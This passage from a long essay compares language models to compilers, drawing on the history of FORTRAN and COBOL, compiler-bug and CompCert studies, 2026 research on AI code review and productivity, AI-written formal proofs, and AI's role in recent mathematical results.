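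In the 1978 discussion recorded in the *Transcript of Question and Answer Section*, Aaron Finerman, who described himself as a skeptical manager at the time, asked Backus why people had accepted FORTRAN so quickly. Backus answered that it was mainly economics. That seems right. Users could test the fear that programs would be too slow, and within a few months they could see that the programs were fast enough.

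### What became of the skills and the jobs

Early textbooks divided programming between a planner, who chose the method, and a coder, who turned it into machine instructions. This division came from the offices of human computers. If it had been accurate, the compiler should have put the coders out of work without affecting the planners.

In practice, the two jobs already overlapped. Coders often had to go back to the mathematics to get a program to work, and some scientists left the whole job to them. Ensmenger finds that during the 1950s most companies stopped distinguishing between the two and called everyone a programmer. Backus compared the new title to calling janitors "custodians".

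According to Ensmenger, FORTRAN and its business counterpart COBOL raised the status of programmers, although the languages' promoters had meant to remove the need for skilled programmers. Because programmers spent less time on addresses and registers, they could do more design and analysis. By 1967 at least 100,000 people worked as programmers in the United States, and industry observers thought employers needed 50,000 more. *Fortune* magazine called programming probably the country's best-paid technological occupation.

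This growth came partly from computers becoming much cheaper and more powerful in the same years, as businesses bought them in large numbers. But compilers clearly did not prevent it. Ryckman noticed one reason at General Motors, where people began writing larger and more complex programs, which soon made the savings meaningless.

Willis Ware, a computing specialist, gave another reason in 1965. He wrote that no improvement in languages would shorten the thinking that programming requires, and he estimated that analyzing and defining the problem took at least half of a project's hours. If analysis takes 50 hours of a 100-hour project, a compiler that reduces the other 50 hours to 10 still leaves a total of 60, and even one that did that work instantly would only halve the total.

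Some of the work moved from programmers to engineers and scientists, who learned FORTRAN in courses of one to three days and wrote their own programs.

The history of compilers has no figures comparable to those for ENIAC's programmers. Ensmenger admits that historians know almost nothing about who the early programmers were or what their working days were like. The move to compilers probably hurt some coders, but the occupation grew, whereas human computing disappeared.

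Most programmers eventually lost the ability to write machine code, or never acquired it. In 1958 the 704 users' association still treated assembly language as the first official way to exchange programs and FORTRAN as the second. FORTRAN II, released that year, let users combine FORTRAN with hand-written routines. Today the knowledge belongs mainly to specialists, such as people who write compilers or operating systems, and security researchers who have only the object program to study. This is deskilling in the literal sense, but the loss has been small for most programmers because they seldom need the skill. They still need to find mistakes in their programs, and they still get plenty of practice at it.

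### Programming without programmers

In 1954 the FORTRAN team wrote that its system "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging". When Backus quoted this in 1978, he added an exclamation mark in brackets. The team had been so optimistic that the first version of the system did little to catch mistakes in source programs.

COBOL, which appeared around 1960, was meant for business and used English words instead of formulas. It drew heavily on FLOW-MATIC, the language of Hopper's business compiler. When developing FLOW-MATIC, Hopper's group had studied more than 500 business programs and found that about 30 verbs covered what they did. An early FLOW-MATIC program compares product numbers in an inventory file with those in a price file. It goes to one operation if the first number is greater, to another if the two are equal, and otherwise to a third.

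Any manager could read this, but to write it, someone has to realize that there are three cases, decide what should happen in each, and remember that one of the files will run out first. People who can do this reliably are programmers, whatever words they use. COBOL made programs easier to read and to move between machines, but companies that adopted it kept hiring programmers.

People made the prediction again in the 1970s and 1980s about "fourth-generation languages". The user of such a language describes the result, such as a list of customers in Ohio who owe more than 500 dollars, and the system works out the steps. In his early-1980s book about these languages, *Application Development Without Programmers*, the consultant James Martin argued that computers were multiplying much faster than programmers, so users would have to build many of their applications themselves.

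He was partly right. Millions of office workers now use database queries and spreadsheets to do tasks that once required a programmer. But these tools did not replace programmers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted more than 1.5 million software developers in 2023, over ten times the number of programmers in 1967.

These forecasts failed for similar reasons. Each new language removed some of the work, but the forecasters treated that part as nearly the whole job. They also assumed that demand for software would stay about the same. A similar forecast could still be right about a tool that also took over the analysis, because such a tool would reduce Ware's 50 hours.

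### How reliable compilers are

Programmers today rarely read the machine code that compilers produce, and when a program misbehaves they nearly always look for the mistake in their own code. They are usually right, but compilers also have bugs. Some crash the compiler and are obvious, while others cause it to produce machine code that runs normally but gives wrong results.

The best-known study of such errors is *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, which Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr of the University of Utah published in 2011. Programmers write much of the software closest to the machine in C. The researchers wrote a program called Csmith that generates random C programs. Nobody knows in advance what a random program should print, so they translated each one with several compilers, ran the results and compared the output. If one compiler's version printed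 something different from the others, that compiler was probably wrong.

This works only if the test program has a single correct meaning. The C standard leaves some operations undefined, such as adding 1 to the largest number a signed integer can hold. Compilers may handle these cases in any way, so Csmith has to avoid them.

Over three years, the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. For example, a version of the widely used compiler GCC that came with the Ubuntu operating system mistranslated a three-line function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, so the function returned true.

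The study doesn't show how often compilers mistranslate ordinary programs. Csmith's programs combine features in ways that no person would, and the researchers ran enormous numbers of them to find failures. Millions of people run programs built with the same few compilers, so a bug that affected common code would usually be found quickly. The bugs that survive tend to require an unusual combination of features, but they are still a concern for someone writing aircraft software.

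A stricter approach for such uses is to prove mathematically that the compiler preserves a program's meaning. Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France did this for CompCert, a C compiler they built. They wrote the proof with Coq, a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. CompCert translates a program in stages, and the proof shows that each stage preserves what the program does. Therefore, if the source program has a defined meaning and CompCert produces an object program, the object program behaves as the source program should.

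Yang and colleagues tested CompCert too. They found some errors in parts that the proof did not cover at the time, and CompCert's developers fixed them. In about six years of processor time, the researchers found no mistranslations in the proved parts, although they had found some in every other compiler they tested. Proving the compiler correct meant accepting somewhat slower programs, which had been Backus's main worry. In 2009 Leroy reported that CompCert's object programs were on average 12 percent slower than those from GCC at its second level of optimization.

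The proof does not cover whether the source program does what its author wanted. The first results of the four-hour job of 1957 were wrong because of a mistake in a FORTRAN statement, and even a perfect compiler would have translated that mistake into machine code.

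## Language models compared with compilers

A compiler lets programmers write formulas without planning addresses and registers. People who describe a program to a language model in English specify even less about how the machine should do the job. Haldar therefore calls language models compilers and expects writing C++ or Java by hand to become as unnecessary as writing assembly language.

### The case for the comparison

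With each step from assembly language to C, Python and then a language model, people say more about the result they want and less about how to produce it. To list a shop's customers alphabetically in assembly language, a programmer writes instructions that fetch two names, compare them letter by letter and swap them if necessary, and also decides where in memory everything goes. In C, the compiler handles the memory addresses, but the programmer may still write the loop that compares and swaps. In Python, the programmer can write `sorted(customers)`. With a language model, the shop's owner can write "list the customers sorted by name".

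Haldar made the comparison in early 2023, when the evidence was modest. Copilot, an early AI coding tool, had solved half of a set of beginners' programming problems from their original descriptions and 60 percent of the rest after someone reworded the descriptions, for a total of 80 percent. Haldar also noticed that when the code was wrong, developers tended to reword the request or write the code themselves rather than debug it. Rewording the request is roughly what compiler users do when they correct the source program instead of the machine code.

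Models have improved so much since 2023 that their error rate that year matters little. Critics now have three main objections, which they often treat as one. They say that a model's output varies from run to run, that no rule defines a correct translation of an English request, and that requests leave out much of what a program has to do.

### Does it matter that the output varies?

*Can chatbots craft correct code?*, an essay from the software security company Trail of Bits, argues that the analogy fails because compilers are deterministic and language models are not. A model asked to "add error handling to this function" may catch errors, check the inputs, return error codes or write a log, and the result may differ the next time. Even if the user turns off the randomness, the next version of the model may respond differently.

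Isaac Vando, in *Nondeterminism's not the problem*, agrees that language models aren't compilers but thinks nondeterminism is the wrong reason. The user can make a model repeatable by having it always take the most probable next word or reuse the same random numbers. Vando repeatedly asked a small model for a one-sentence story about a broken robot, and the story changed unless one of these settings was used. These settings don't guarantee identical output in every case, but they come close.

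Vando imagines a compiler that picks registers at random. It would produce different machine code each time, but the program would still work. By contrast, a model that always sorts by first name for an owner who wanted to sort by surname is repeatable, but it does the wrong task every time.

In *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, Haldar points out that engineers routinely build reliable systems from unreliable parts, and that programmers can do the same with clear specifications, tests and feedback. This is good advice, but it weakens the comparison between language models and compilers. Most programmers don't test whether their compiler translated correctly, because they can usually assume that it did. In the approach Haldar describes, much of the reliability comes from the checks around the model.

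A language model may write different code each time it is given the same request. This variation doesn't matter if people keep the code they tested, but it does if they discard the code and generate it again, because tests of the old program are little evidence that the new one works.

### What counts as a correct translation?

Vando's own objection is that programming languages have rules that define what each statement does, and English requests don't. The rules of Java fill 892 pages. If a program doesn't behave as those rules specify, the Java software has a fault that someone can fix. The proof about the CompCert compiler depends on such rules, and nobody could even state a similar theorem for "list the customers sorted by name".

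Trail of Bits argues that meaning can get lost even when the source is code. Its example is a C function that adds 1 to a whole number. Three leading models of late 2025 all translated it into the obvious Python function. On most machines, the largest number the C version can handle is 2,147,483,647, and adding 1 to it is undefined in C. Python has no such limit and returns 2,147,483,648.

Trail of Bits counts this as a change of meaning, but it isn't one by the standard for compilers, because the two functions agree wherever C defines the result. The original programmer might have relied on what one compiler did with the largest number, but neither a model nor a person could learn that from the function alone, so the problem is missing information, not a bad translation. The lack of rules is a problem with English requests rather than with language models, since a model's translation from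 C to Python can be checked against rules.

Trail of Bits gives a second, stronger example. Vendetect, a tool that finds copied code, crashed for one developer, who asked Claude for help. Claude attributed the crash to a complicated function and rewrote it. This stopped the crash, but the tool no longer produced results and its automatic tests failed. The crash had occurred because the developer's project contained two files whose names differed only in capital letters, which the computer's file system treated as the same file. The original function worked, but Claude's detailed explanation had seemed plausible even to the tool's author.

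### 32 ways to sort a list

Keles asks what would happen if such errors disappeared and a model always produced a reasonable program. Requests would still be underspecified, because many different programs would satisfy them. "Give me a note-taking app" describes a huge number of possible apps, and even the request for a sorted customer list leaves at least five choices open:

| Choice | One answer | Another answer |
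|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | Ignore them | Put capitals before small letters |
| Accents | Treat É as E | Put É after all unaccented letters |
| Name to sort by | First name | Surname |
| Order | A to Z | Z to A |
| Customers with the same name | Oldest account first | Newest account first |

With two answers to each, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 different programs, and all of them list the customers sorted by name. For a shop with four customers, three of the programs give these lists, all from A to Z:

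| Sorted by | Result |
|---|---|
| First name, ignoring capitals and accents | Ana Zidar, bo Young, Élodie Adams, Zoe Brown |
| First name, capitals first and accents last | Ana Zidar, Zoe Brown, bo Young, Élodie Adams |
| Surname | Élodie Adams, Zoe Brown, bo Young, Ana Zidar |

Python's `sorted` gives the second list if the program stores each first name before the surname. A programmer who types that line may not have thought about accents either, but can look up how Python sorts them. The shop owner has no manual for how a model will interpret the request.

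If a model guessed each preference correctly 90 percent of the time, and the guesses were independent, it would get all five right about 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). The owner might not notice a wrong guess about how to handle accented names, for example, until a customer with such a name signed up.

A vague request to a language model now produces a working program immediately, though Keles doesn't claim that vague requirements are new. Writing the program by hand forces people to face at least some of the choices the request left open. With a model, they can look at the result, ask for a change and repeat until it seems good enough. Keles worries that people will end up choosing among finished programs they don't really understand, and thinks the willingness to specify what one wants will become a central skill.

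### Is it a mistake to program in English?

In the late 1970s, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra attacked the idea of programming in ordinary language in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*. Its supporters thought that machines that understood ordinary language would take over more of people's work. Dijkstra replied that the total amount of work isn't fixed, because people and machines also have to communicate, and a poor choice of language can make more work for both.

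Dijkstra considered formal notation a privilege, because a few simple rules exclude nonsense that is almost impossible to avoid in ordinary language. For instance, "Email the new customers and suppliers" doesn't make clear whether to email all the suppliers or only the new ones. In algebra the two readings look different, as *n*(*c* + *s*) and *nc* + *s*. Dijkstra guessed that if computers had accepted only ordinary language from the start, people might have needed a few thousand years to develop a usable formal system for them.

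He also suspected that machines programmed in ordinary language would be as hard to use as to make. He was wrong for many purposes, since people with no training now get working programs from language models. His point about precision has held up better. Vando similarly argues that proposals to give requests strict rules would turn them into another programming language and leave users writing code again.

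General knowledge, like strict rules, can settle what a request means. Jackson, who also rejects the comparison with compilers, finds it "incredibly useful" that models use such knowledge to fill gaps. If a programmer asks for a social network where only friends can see a user's posts, a model will treat friendship as mutual and let users see their own posts without being told to. Jackson therefore advises programmers to describe a problem in terms of users and friends, rather than translate it into abstract mathematics first, as teachers used to recommend.

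The 59 percent figure is too pessimistic for the customer list because a model has general knowledge. It would be unlikely to sort the names from Z to A, and it could guess that a shop wants the sort to ignore capitals. The main uncertainty is whether to sort by first name or surname, and a good human programmer would have to guess or ask about that too.

Jackson adds that models may make the sensible assumption even when the request contradicts it. That can help a careless user, but a compiler that ignored explicit instructions would be defective. Jackson also warns that models often fill gaps incorrectly and sometimes call library functions that don't exist. The same invented names recur, so attackers can publish malicious code under those names and wait for someone to use it.

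### Keeping the request or the code

*Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy* (Eline, 2026) describes compilers as products of a community. The major ones are dependable despite their bugs because, when a bug is reported, developers can find the faulty code, fix it and add a test that detects the bug if it returns. IBM's correction cards for FORTRAN were an early version of this. Nobody can do the same with a language model, because nobody can find which of its weights, the numbers set by training, caused a particular mistake and change only those. A company can train a better model, but the mistake may remain.

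This difference between compilers and language models affects users less if they keep the code the model wrote. It is ordinary code, so programmers can find a mistake in it, fix it and add a test, as they would with a colleague's work.

With a compiler, programmers maintain the source program and treat the machine code as disposable. Vando quotes a common prediction that programmers will soon maintain only specifications and have a model regenerate the code each time. Suppose the shop's first program sorts by first name and someone corrects the code to sort by surname. If the owner later generates a new program from the original request, the correction is lost. To keep it, the owner has to add it and every later decision to the request, which grows into something close to a program.

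Jackson wants developers to save their requests together with a record of which code each one produced. This would help people understand later why a program works as it does, but they would still need the code.

In practice, programmers mostly maintain the code. The large studies of 2026 measure AI's output as changes to existing projects, which a model usually must read before adding to them. A model used this way is more like a colleague who edits the program than like a compiler. Trail of Bits recommends treating its work like that of a junior developer new to the project.

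### Do people still read the code?

A programmer usually submits a proposed code change, called a pull request, for a colleague to review before it is accepted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI affected this review process at a software company. The company's technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output within a year. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labeled about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI.

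The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Human reviews also became less thorough. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half.

FORTRAN's early users stopped reading machine code after they had inspected it and found it acceptable. At this company, people also had too much to read, as the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold. Pull requests labeled as AI's work were about as likely to get a human review as others by the same author in the same month, so developers don't seem to have decided that AI's code needed less checking than other code.

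Two measures showed no sudden collapse in code quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures can't detect mistakes that nobody has noticed yet, or code that will be hard to change in two years.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organizations that develop AI. Changes with traceable AI use typically got human review less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people caused it. Human comments per thousand lines fell for all kinds of changes, including those with no sign of AI use.

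Programmers are therefore reading less code, as Haldar predicted, but most haven't stopped. They may also be getting worse at reading it, if AI users in general resemble the engineers learning the Trio library, who did worst on questions about finding errors.

### More code, but how much more software?

AI writes a much larger share of new code in some settings than in others. Anthropic stated in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024 (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*, October 2026). Few companies are likely to match this, because Anthropic sells Claude and has unusual access to it. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognize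 AI-written functions and ran it on over 30 million code changes by 160,097 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29 percent of Python functions in the United States. Their data are older than Anthropic's and come from ordinary public code.

Such shares don't measure how much more people produce. At the company studied by He and colleagues, the average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To separate AI's effect from other changes, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, and adjusted for the change among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same. For example, if a developer went from 20 pull requests to 30 after starting to use AI, while comparable colleagues went from 20 to 22, the estimated effect would be 1.5 / 1.1, or about 1.36 times as many pull requests.

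The main estimate was 1.46 times. The rest of the increase affected everyone at once, so AI may or may not have caused it. The estimate is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use AI, and two alternative methods put the average effect of adoption at under 20 percent. The company also had unlimited access to AI tools. In code projects started since 2022, output rose by 44 percent when developers adopted AI, but in older projects it rose by only 12 percent, which could be chance.

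A pull request is only a step towards usable software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the estimated output of developers who had adopted autocomplete, AI agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone, compared with what they would have produced without these tools.

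| Measure | Output with AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still do the later steps, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. AI would produce a 30 percent rise if it made 23 percent of the work behind a release instantaneous and left the rest as slow as before, since 1 / 0.77 is about 1.3. Similarly, FORTRAN reduced total costs at General Motors much less than it reduced programming effort.

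The researchers found more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no rise in total use during the apps' first three months. The extra apps may be of poor quality, or people may need longer to find them. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, which is a large part of the industry, so it may miss some of the benefit.

*FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, which sells an AI coding agent, tests the quality of AI's code changes more directly. More than 20 open-source maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, wrote tasks based on those projects. Each task took over 40 hours to prepare. A solution scores zero if it fails any "blocking" requirement, which *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines as one that a maintainer would treat as a hard stop. Otherwise, the score depends on which weighted criteria the solution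 meets.

Many of these requirements do not appear in the request. For example, the request may describe a bug in one part of the program when the same bug exists in another, and a thorough programmer would fix both. The benchmark therefore measures how well models handle underspecified requests. When the benchmark launched in October 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5 percent, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8 percent. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

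These scores are weighted averages, so they don't mean that maintainers would accept almost half of the changes. The standard is also stricter than the one people meet in practice. In 80 percent of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project accepted, often because Cognition's checks revealed special cases that the original change didn't handle.

### What tests and proofs can guarantee

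Tests can supply part of the guarantee that English lacks. The shop owner could write down the four customers in surname order and accept only a program that produces that list. Of the 32 programs, 10 pass. Eight of these sort by surname from A to Z. The other two sort by *first name* from Z to A, ignoring capitals and putting É after Z, which happens to give the same order for these four people. Adding a customer called Abe Cole to the test would make both fail, because he should come third by surname and those two programs put him last. The remaining eight would still not all put a customer called de Vries in the same place.

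A programmer can write a specification in a formal language and use a proof assistant to check a proof that the program satisfies it for every possible input. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing these proofs an ideal job for language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model tries again. Kleppmann would rather have AI-written code with a proof than handwritten code without one.

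Such proofs used to take too much labor for most software. seL4, the core of an operating system, has only about 8,700 lines of code, but verifying it took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

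The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of strange inputs to make it crash. A fuzz test can't try every input, because there are about 1.2 × 10²⁴ possible inputs of ten bytes alone, and trying them all at a billion a second would take 38 million years. According to the Russian technology site OpenNET (2026), the researchers automatically converted existing fuzz tests into formal specifications requiring that no input of up to 64 megabytes crash the program. Claude then wrote proofs for Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq.

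The proofs came to about 180 million lines. A typical program had 18,000 machine instructions and 600,000 lines of proof. Nobody needs to read the proofs, because Rocq checks every line. While writing them, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library. No proof of a program with such a bug could succeed until the bug was fixed.

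The proofs are about the compiled machine code, so they don't depend on the compiler having translated the source code correctly. In that respect they give more assurance than a proof about the source code, though they do depend on a mathematical description of the processor and operating system. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) also notes that they cover 239 specific entry points to the libraries, not everything the libraries can do.

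### What is left to the specification

A program can run without crashing and still make mistakes, such as sorting customers by the wrong name. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with such mistakes, in which a program breaks the unwritten rules of how it should work. They rarely cause the kind of failure that automatic tools detect. The October project could cover so many libraries partly because hardly any program should crash, whatever its purpose. Before anyone can prove that a program gives the right results, someone has to state what those results are. A published standard already did this for zlib, a method of compressing data, and Claude proved that the version in the Linux operating system follows that standard.

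Even a simple specification is easy to get wrong. Suppose the shop's specification requires only that the names in the output be in alphabetical order. A program that prints nothing would satisfy it. The specification must also require the output to list each customer exactly as many times as the input does, and it must still settle the five choices.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives real examples of valid proofs and specifications that do not capture what was intended. In one, a program that translates mathematics into formal statements was given the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The program made *x* a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. An if-then statement with an impossible condition is automatically true, so a proof assistant would accept the formal version of the false claim.

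A proof may also describe the wrong program. When researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how the database Etcd keeps its copies in agreement, it returned essentially the textbook version of the method. The description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100 percent for correct notation but only about 46 percent for matching the real program. The October proofs avoid this problem because they work on the machine code itself.

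Errors can also come from the software underneath a program. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzz tests on a verified version of zlib exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that the program needs to run.

Letting another model check the specification helps only partly. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of specifications that language models wrote for Verus, a verification tool. Some specifications accepted wrong outputs and others rejected correct ones. When the researchers used language models as judges, they missed a quarter of these failures.

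## Handing over proof in research mathematics

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, two mathematicians at the University of Illinois, proved that four colors are enough to color any map. People had been trying to prove this since 1852. A computer carried out part of the proof, and that part was too long for anyone to check by hand. In 2026 AI found whole proofs, including proofs of some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics.

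### The four-color theorem

The theorem is about flat maps on which countries that share a stretch of border must have different colors. If some maps needed five colors, there would be one with the fewest countries. If a country on that map had only three neighbors, merging it with one of them would give a map with fewer countries, so four colors would be enough. When the country was restored, its neighbors would have at most three colors between them. That would leave a fourth for it, so the original map wouldn't need five. The smallest map that needs five colors therefore can't contain a country with three neighbors.

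Mathematicians call an arrangement of countries reducible if it cannot appear in the smallest map needing five colors. Every map has a country with five neighbors or fewer, and the hard cases are four and five. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published an argument for both, but in 1890 Percy Heawood found a mistake in the case of five. Appel and Haken replaced that case with a list of nearly 2,000 larger arrangements. They showed, mostly by hand, that the smallest map needing five colors would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then took over a thousand hours to show that every one is reducible.

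The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that a person must be able to survey a proof, that is, to read it through and see that the conclusion follows. Nobody could survey the computer's part, so anyone who accepted the theorem was relying on evidence that the machine and its program worked, much as a physicist relies on an instrument. Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians who accepted the theorem as proven had changed what they meant by a proof.

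Paul Teller, another philosopher, replied a year later that surveying is only how people check a proof. Kempe's argument supports Teller's view, because any mathematician could survey it, yet none reported the mistake for eleven years. Many mathematicians complained instead that going through 2,000 cases doesn't explain why four colors are enough, a problem that no amount of checking could fix.

Mathematicians gradually got used to such proofs. *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (2026), an essay by Klowden, a researcher in art, and the mathematician Terence Tao, describes the habits that helped. Authors published code that others could run, kept the computed parts in separate, clearly stated lemmas, and added data for checking that the results made sense. These habits brought mathematics closer to the natural sciences, as Tymoczko had expected.

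In 1998 Thomas Hales finished a proof that nobody can stack equal balls more densely than grocers stack oranges, which Johannes Kepler had conjectured in 1611. The proof depended on long computations, and after several years the referees reported that they were 99 percent certain it was correct. Some mathematicians wanted more certainty, and Hales led a project to write out the whole argument for proof assistants to check, which took until 2014. Georges Gonthier had already done this for the four-color theorem in 2005.

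With a proof assistant, readers have to trust the assistant's checking program, which is also used for thousands of other proofs, rather than a program written specially for one theorem. They also have to make sure that the formal statement means what it should. Klowden and Tao give an example of a bad statement that resembles the faulty software specifications. According to Fermat's last theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in natural numbers when n is greater than 2. If the formal version includes 0 among the natural numbers, the theorem becomes false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³.

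In all these cases people planned the proof, and the computer did only the transformation stage, by working through cases or checking steps. These examples are good precedents for trusting a result that nobody can read in full, but they offer little guidance about a machine that plans the proof.

### Proofs found by AI

On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians launched a project called First Proof by posting ten test problems for AI. The problems came from their own research, and they had solved each one in about five pages but had not published the answers, so no model could have copied them. *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Avigad, 2026) reports that the two commercial systems the mathematicians tried did poorly. AI developers had until 13 February to try their own systems. Google DeepMind's Aletheia solved six of the ten, and an internal OpenAI system solved five, according to the Heidelberg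 Laureate Forum's *The Mathematician's Essay*.

A second batch tested four systems that used models available to the public by 28 May. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, reports that expert referees passed at least one solution to seven of the ten problems, and that computing costs were tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. The two batches aren't directly comparable, because the first batch's six is the result for one private system, while the seven is the combined result for four. But within four months, anyone who could pay could get results that had required a laboratory's internal system.

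Much more famous problems followed in the autumn. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and there was a million-dollar prize for settling whether a smooth flow always stays smooth. On 8 September, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that speeds can become infinite when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof, written with heavy use of AI, that speeds can become infinite even without an outside force. Tao described it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November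 2026).

The Riemann hypothesis was resolved the same month. *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists it with both Navier–Stokes results among the problems that people resolved with substantial help from AI. Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns how many primes there are below a number N, a question that mathematicians had studied with factor tables. For one million, a formula of Gauss's gives about 78,628, while the true count is 78,498, a difference of 130. The hypothesis implies that the difference at one million can't be more than about 550, and that this limit grows only slightly faster than the square root of N. No table could have proved this, because the claim covers infinitely many numbers and a table is finite.

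djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, measures the change more broadly. The author ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the average was less than one a year and the record was four. The author also tested the idea that AI succeeds mainly by finding counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of people's results over the past decade, so the idea has no support.

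The ranking measures fame, and famous problems with short statements are the ones people are most likely to try on an AI. It leaves out questions that only a few specialists know about, and it can't count new theories, because nobody lists a theory as an open problem before someone has built it. Even so, this bias could hardly explain a rate sixteen times that of the best earlier year.

### Has mathematics been here before?

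In a March 2025 thread, Terence Tao listed tasks that mathematicians used to do and machines have since taken over. In the first millennium, mathematicians calculated the date of Easter, which depends on where the year falls in a 19-year cycle of the moon. In the age of sail they computed tables for navigators, and in the Second World War they worked on ballistics and codebreaking. Computers now do almost all of this calculation, but naval academies still teach spherical trigonometry, ships still carry printed tables in case their instruments fail, and people still direct scientific computing.

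Mathematics survived the loss of each of these tasks. Dutykh thinks it also moved up a level each time, and expects AI to move mathematicians up another. But most of the human computers do not seem to have moved up with their discipline.

Mathematicians have also feared for their subject before. Avigad (2026), in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, recalls the long dispute over the abstract methods that spread in the early twentieth century. As late as 1964, the number theorist Carl Ludwig Siegel compared the author of a new textbook to a pig that had broken into a beautiful garden, and feared that "senseless abstraction" would kill mathematics before the century ended. Abstract methods are now the normal way to do number theory. Shalit (2026), in *What's not new*, finds the current despair familiar. Shalit jokes that colleagues should have had their existential crisis decades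 ago, since hardly anyone outside a specialty has ever cared about a typical result in pure mathematics.

These examples support the claim that mathematicians adapt, but each differs from handing proof to AI. Siegel's opponents were people, and their methods gave other mathematicians more to do. For Easter dates and navigation tables, someone had written down the procedure before a machine carried it out. No such procedure exists for proving an open conjecture, which is why mathematicians considered that work the higher level.

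Dutykh's prediction also requires that some higher level of work remain for people. When computers took over arithmetic, applied mathematicians could design methods of calculation and prove that they worked. Language models can now do much of both. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) think that people will still be needed to formulate questions and decide which ones matter. They admit that AI may eventually become better at this too, but argue that mathematics also exists to increase human understanding. This is a good reason for people to keep doing mathematics, but it differs from Dutykh's claim because it would hold even if no higher level of work existed.

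### Work that mathematicians value

Klowden and Tao consider AI a natural continuation of earlier tools, but they argue that technologies like the internet and typesetting software mostly changed "secondary aspects" of the profession, such as how people communicated results, while AI can create the results themselves. A proof therefore no longer shows that someone did the thinking that proofs used to require.

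The claim needs the word "mostly" because computers had helped to create proofs since at least 1976, and the Los Alamos computation of 1955 led mathematicians to a new theory. But people chose the strategy for the four-color proof and noticed that the Los Alamos result was strange. The claim holds if it means that earlier machines left the main ideas to people.

Dutykh reports Nilima Nigam's objection that calculators automated tasks that had no value when done by hand, whereas AI automates the parts of mathematics that mathematicians value most. *Math after AI* (2026) gives a reason to take this seriously. Its author's favorite activity was to stare at a blank sheet of paper and think about mathematics, and the author doubts that anyone would stay in the profession without enjoying it.

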